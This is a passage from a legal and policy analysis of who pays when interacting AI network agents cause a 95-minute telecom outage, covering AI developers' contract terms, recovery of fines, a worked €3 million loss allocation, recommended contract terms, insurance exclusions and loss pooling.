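New AI laws wouldn't necessarily change this. The EU has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make fault easier to prove. In the United States, Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill to hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That alone wouldn't help the restaurant, because courts don't compensate its kind of loss. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns models' hacking skills, so it has little to do with accidental outages.

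Most of the shortfall existed long before AI agents. The restaurant would also get nothing if an engineer had moved the traffic or a contractor had dug up a cable. A law that compensated it only when an agent was at fault would treat identical losses differently, and after every outage the parties would argue about whether an agent had made the decision. If governments think businesses should recover more, they would do better to raise compensation for all outages that are long or caused by carelessness, whether or not an agent was involved. The case for a special rule is stronger for injured people, because an agent's complexity can stop them from proving a claim that the law already recognises. The EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions address that problem directly, while English law so far relies on judges to address it.

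## Recovering the loss from suppliers and insurers

An operator can try to recover the fine, the credits and the repair bill from its suppliers and insurers, but it will usually get back only a small part. Suppliers cap what they owe, model developers promise very little, and insurance often doesn't cover a short outage.

Each company normally claims from the one it has a contract with. The operator claims from supplier B, which sold it the routing agent, and supplier B claims from the model's developer. The operator could sue the developer directly in negligence, but most of its loss is pure economic loss, which courts rarely compensate.

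Compensation paid to an injured caller is an exception. In England, a company that has compensated an injured person can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same injury, even if the two have no contract. The operator would still have to show that the developer was liable to the caller.

### What model developers promise

Network suppliers usually negotiate their contracts with operators in private. Model developers and cloud companies publish standard terms, although a large customer can often negotiate its own.

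Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, offer its models "as is", with no promise of accurate outputs or uninterrupted service. The customer must judge where a person should review the outputs. Each side's liability is limited to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, even in a negligence claim.

OpenAI promises slightly more. Its May 2025 services agreement guarantees that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. The agreement has the same 12-month cap but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap still applied in 2026, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

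Google Cloud also caps its liability at 12 months' fees. Its service terms state that its generative AI services are "not designed for or intended to meet Customer's regulatory, legal, or other obligations", so an operator would struggle to argue later that it had relied on the model to comply with the law.

All three companies give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss from a particular kind of claim. These indemnities cover claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property, but not fines, service credits or injuries.

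#### Limits on use in networks

Some uses of a model in a live network may break its developer's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include critical infrastructure. The rule covers actions that materially affect people's access to essential services, as rerouting 60,000 mobile users surely does. If the routing agent ran on an OpenAI model, it is unclear whether a standing approval would count as human review, just as it is unclear whether one would satisfy the UK's two-person rule.

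Supplier B could owe OpenAI money if it breaks the policy. Under the services agreement, a customer that breaks the policies must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to that obligation. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for the actions of its agentic features, the authority they give those features and how they oversee them.

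Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans the use of its models to facilitate the disruption of telecoms networks or power grids. The ban seems aimed at deliberate harm, since the policy doesn't categorically exclude any industry. It has stricter rules for equipment that could injure people, such as high-voltage circuits, if a model controls it without human approval:

- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
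- The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic.
- Something other than the model must enforce limits such as the maximum voltage.

An agent that switches high-voltage equipment on the grid would probably have to meet all three conditions, but one that only reroutes phone traffic probably wouldn't.

Google Cloud (2025) bars customers from using its services for "High-Risk Activities" and, unless the terms for a particular service allow it, from operating a telecommunications service with its products. According to ConductAtlas, Google explicitly extended these limits to AI agents in October 2026. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian runs on Google's Gemini models, so some terms evidently allow such work. A smaller operator should get written permission for its own use.

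| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Services match their documentation | None that generative AI will meet the customer's legal obligations |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Indemnity for customers | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
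| Main limit for network operators | Safeguards on dangerous physical actions | Human review of high-stakes actions | No high-risk activities, and no telecoms service unless the service terms allow it |

### Whether a supplier can reimburse a fine

An operator should assume it will pay any fine itself. A contract can include a promise to reimburse fines, but a court may refuse to enforce that promise, because a fine is meant to punish the company that broke the rule.

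English courts have both allowed and refused claims to recover a fine from someone else. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the law had made the company itself responsible. In *Osman v Moss* (1970), a driver who had not known he was uninsured recovered his fine from the brokers whose negligence had left him without cover.

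An operator in the example outage looks more like Safeway than the driver, because Ofcom would fine it for failing to take its own precautions, such as checking how its agents might interact. Neither case concerned a telecoms operator or a supplier's express promise to reimburse a fine, so whether an operator can recover a fine from a supplier remains open, and other countries may treat the question differently.

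The operator has a better chance of recovering the cost of repairs, investigations and compensation than of recovering the fine, so it should list these costs separately in its claim.

### Who bears the €3 million

Suppose the example outage costs the operator €3 million:

- €1 million for the fine
- €1 million for credits of €200 each to 5,000 business customers
- €800,000 for repairs, investigation and lawyers
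- €200,000 for the injured caller's compensation and legal costs

Supplier B's contract caps its liability at its annual fees of €400,000. Supplier A's contract has no cap, but doesn't cover how its agent should interact with others. Suppose also that the operator can't pass on the fine and that the other €2 million counts as recoverable loss.

| Outcome | Supplier A pays | Supplier B pays | Operator bears |
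|---|---|---|---|
| Neither supplier broke its contract | €0 | €0 | €3,000,000 |
| Supplier B broke its contract and the cap holds | €0 | €400,000 | €2,600,000 |
| Both broke their contracts, and supplier A pays a third of the recoverable loss | €667,000 | €400,000 | €1,933,000 |
| Supplier B was grossly negligent and loses its cap | €0 | €2,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

The operator's most realistic successful claim would recover €400,000 from supplier B, leaving the operator to bear 87% of the loss. To win it, the operator must show that supplier B broke a promise, for example that its agent would check a destination before sending traffic there. Supplier B would again cite the old inventory in its defence.

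The claim against supplier A is weaker. English law generally requires a company that provides a service to use reasonable care, even if the contract doesn't mention it. But supplier A's agent put an idle gateway to sleep exactly as the operator had approved. A court would have to find that a careful supplier would have warned the operator about other agents.

Supplier B is unlikely to recover much from the model's developer. If it paid the developer €60,000 for the year, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its claim to that amount. It would also need to prove a breach, and a model that chose a sleeping gateway because an inventory showed it as awake may well have worked as documented.

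### Autonomy and the choice of permissions

Greater autonomy could shift some responsibility from the operator to the agent's suppliers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm. The argument is that a supplier that sells an agent as able to run a network alone should have designed it to do so safely. Nobody at the operator chose gateway 2, so the operator had no chance to catch that mistake.

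The supplier can argue that the operator gave the agent its autonomy. An agent can move 60,000 users only if its login allows it, and the operator chose the login, gave the standing approval and left out the cross-check. Pinsent Masons notes that the taskforce also considers how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. A developer can reduce its liability, but not eliminate it, by proving that the claimant was partly at fault.

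Both arguments have merit, but they concern different decisions. Supplier B decided whether its agent would check a destination, and the operator decided how much damage the agent could do if it didn't check. The model's developer made neither decision, so the autonomy argument is much stronger against supplier B than against the developer.

The dispute over the operator's share of fault may matter less than the €400,000 cap on supplier B's liability. If supplier B would otherwise owe the full €2 million, a court would have to find the operator more than 80% at fault to reduce what supplier B owes below the cap. The dispute matters more for claims the cap doesn't cover, such as one by the injured caller.

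Suppliers have a stronger defence if a criminal manipulates the agent. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have used its power to stop it.

### Terms to agree before signing

Four contract terms would settle many of these disputes before an outage:

- Access to logs: supplier B hands over every entry for the affected period within 24 hours, including what the agent read, without waiting for anyone to prove fault.
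- Notice of model changes: supplier B gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or changes the agent's instructions, and the operator can refuse the change until it has tested it.
- Testing against other agents: the contract names who tests the agents together, in which simulated network, and after which changes. The operator needs matching terms with both suppliers.
- Help with investigations: supplier B provides engineers within hours and reruns the agent if asked, even if the contract has since ended.

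The third term would do the most to fill the gap in supplier A's contract. If supplier A had agreed to test its agent with the routing agent but hadn't, the operator could claim breach of contract.

Supplier B may struggle to offer notice of model changes, because it depends on the model's developer. OpenAI promises to tell customers about an update that materially reduces what a service can do, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Google Cloud generally gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. Neither promise clearly covers a new model that works better overall but chooses routes differently. Supplier B could instead commit to using a fixed version of the model for as long as the developer offers it.

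These terms help establish who is at fault, but the cap still limits how much the operator recovers. If the operator negotiated a cap of five years' fees for outages, supplier B could owe the whole €2 million instead of €400,000. Supplier B would probably charge more for the higher cap, and the operator would need to check that the supplier had the money or insurance to pay.

According to GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI*, leaders from eight large European operators agreed in Oslo in November 2025 that contracts remain important but that operators must also keep checking suppliers after signing. They accepted that responsibility for how AI is used "still sits internally".

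### What insurance covers

An operator's existing insurance may cover little of the €3 million loss. Cyber insurance can cover income lost to a system failure even if nobody attacked the network, but often only once the outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours. The example outage lasted 95 minutes. Liability insurance may cover the injured caller's claim, but it often excludes service credits because the operator agreed to them by contract.

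Some insurers have also started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the policy-drafting company Verisk, to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of liability policy that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so an operator has to read its own policy to find out whether it contains one.

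Dedicated AI insurance is also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools through a company called Armilla. Cover that pays out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level suits a chatbot better than a routing agent, because a routing agent might work well for months and then cause an outage with a single bad decision.

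An operator with both general and AI insurance could still have its claim refused under both policies. The general insurer would have a reason to blame the AI agent, while the AI insurer would have a reason to blame the permissions the operator gave it. The operator should ask both insurers in advance how they would treat an outage with both causes.

#### When one model fails at many operators

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 50 operators, and each has a 2% chance of a €3 million outage every year. The insurer would pay an average of €3 million a year. If the outages are independent, it would pay more than €15 million in only about one year in 2,000.

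Now suppose all 50 agents run on the same model, so a flawed update makes them all fail together. The average cost is still €3 million a year, but the insurer faces a 2% chance each year of paying €150 million at once. It has to hold much more money in reserve, charge more or exclude the risk.

Supplier B has the same problem. If it served all 50 operators, even its capped liability could reach €20 million in one night, and it might go bankrupt before paying. This risk is a fair argument for caps, although it doesn't justify setting them as low as one year's fees.

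Parametrix, a company that models and insures outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies a total of $5.4 billion. It estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

### Making suppliers liable or pooling losses

*Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends changing the law so that service providers can be held liable for harm from AI systems, because they are often best placed to pay compensation. It would also require a way to interrupt an agent, disclosure of source code, and "trace codes" to track failures that happen together. Trace codes would help an insurer see that claims from 50 operators had a single cause.

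Liability gives suppliers a direct reason to make their agents safer. The argument that suppliers are better able to pay is weaker in telecoms, because a national operator may be much richer than the company that sold it an agent. Liability has little effect if suppliers can limit it by contract, so a new law would have to specify whether such caps still apply.

A pool can cover losses too large for one company. The US nuclear industry has had one under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor owner must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the owners contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. A similar pool in which 50 operators each contributed up to €1 million would raise up to €50 million, a third of the shared loss in the example above. Including suppliers and model developers would raise more and make the companies that can prevent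 a common failure help pay for it.

Pools can weaken the incentive to be careful, because a careless member spreads its losses among the others. Charging riskier members more would help, but nobody yet has enough data on outages caused by AI agents to set those charges accurately.

For a single outage of €3 million, a higher cap on supplier B's liability would be simpler than a pool and would give supplier B more reason to test its agent. A pool makes more sense for the €150 million case, with each company first paying a fixed part of its own loss.
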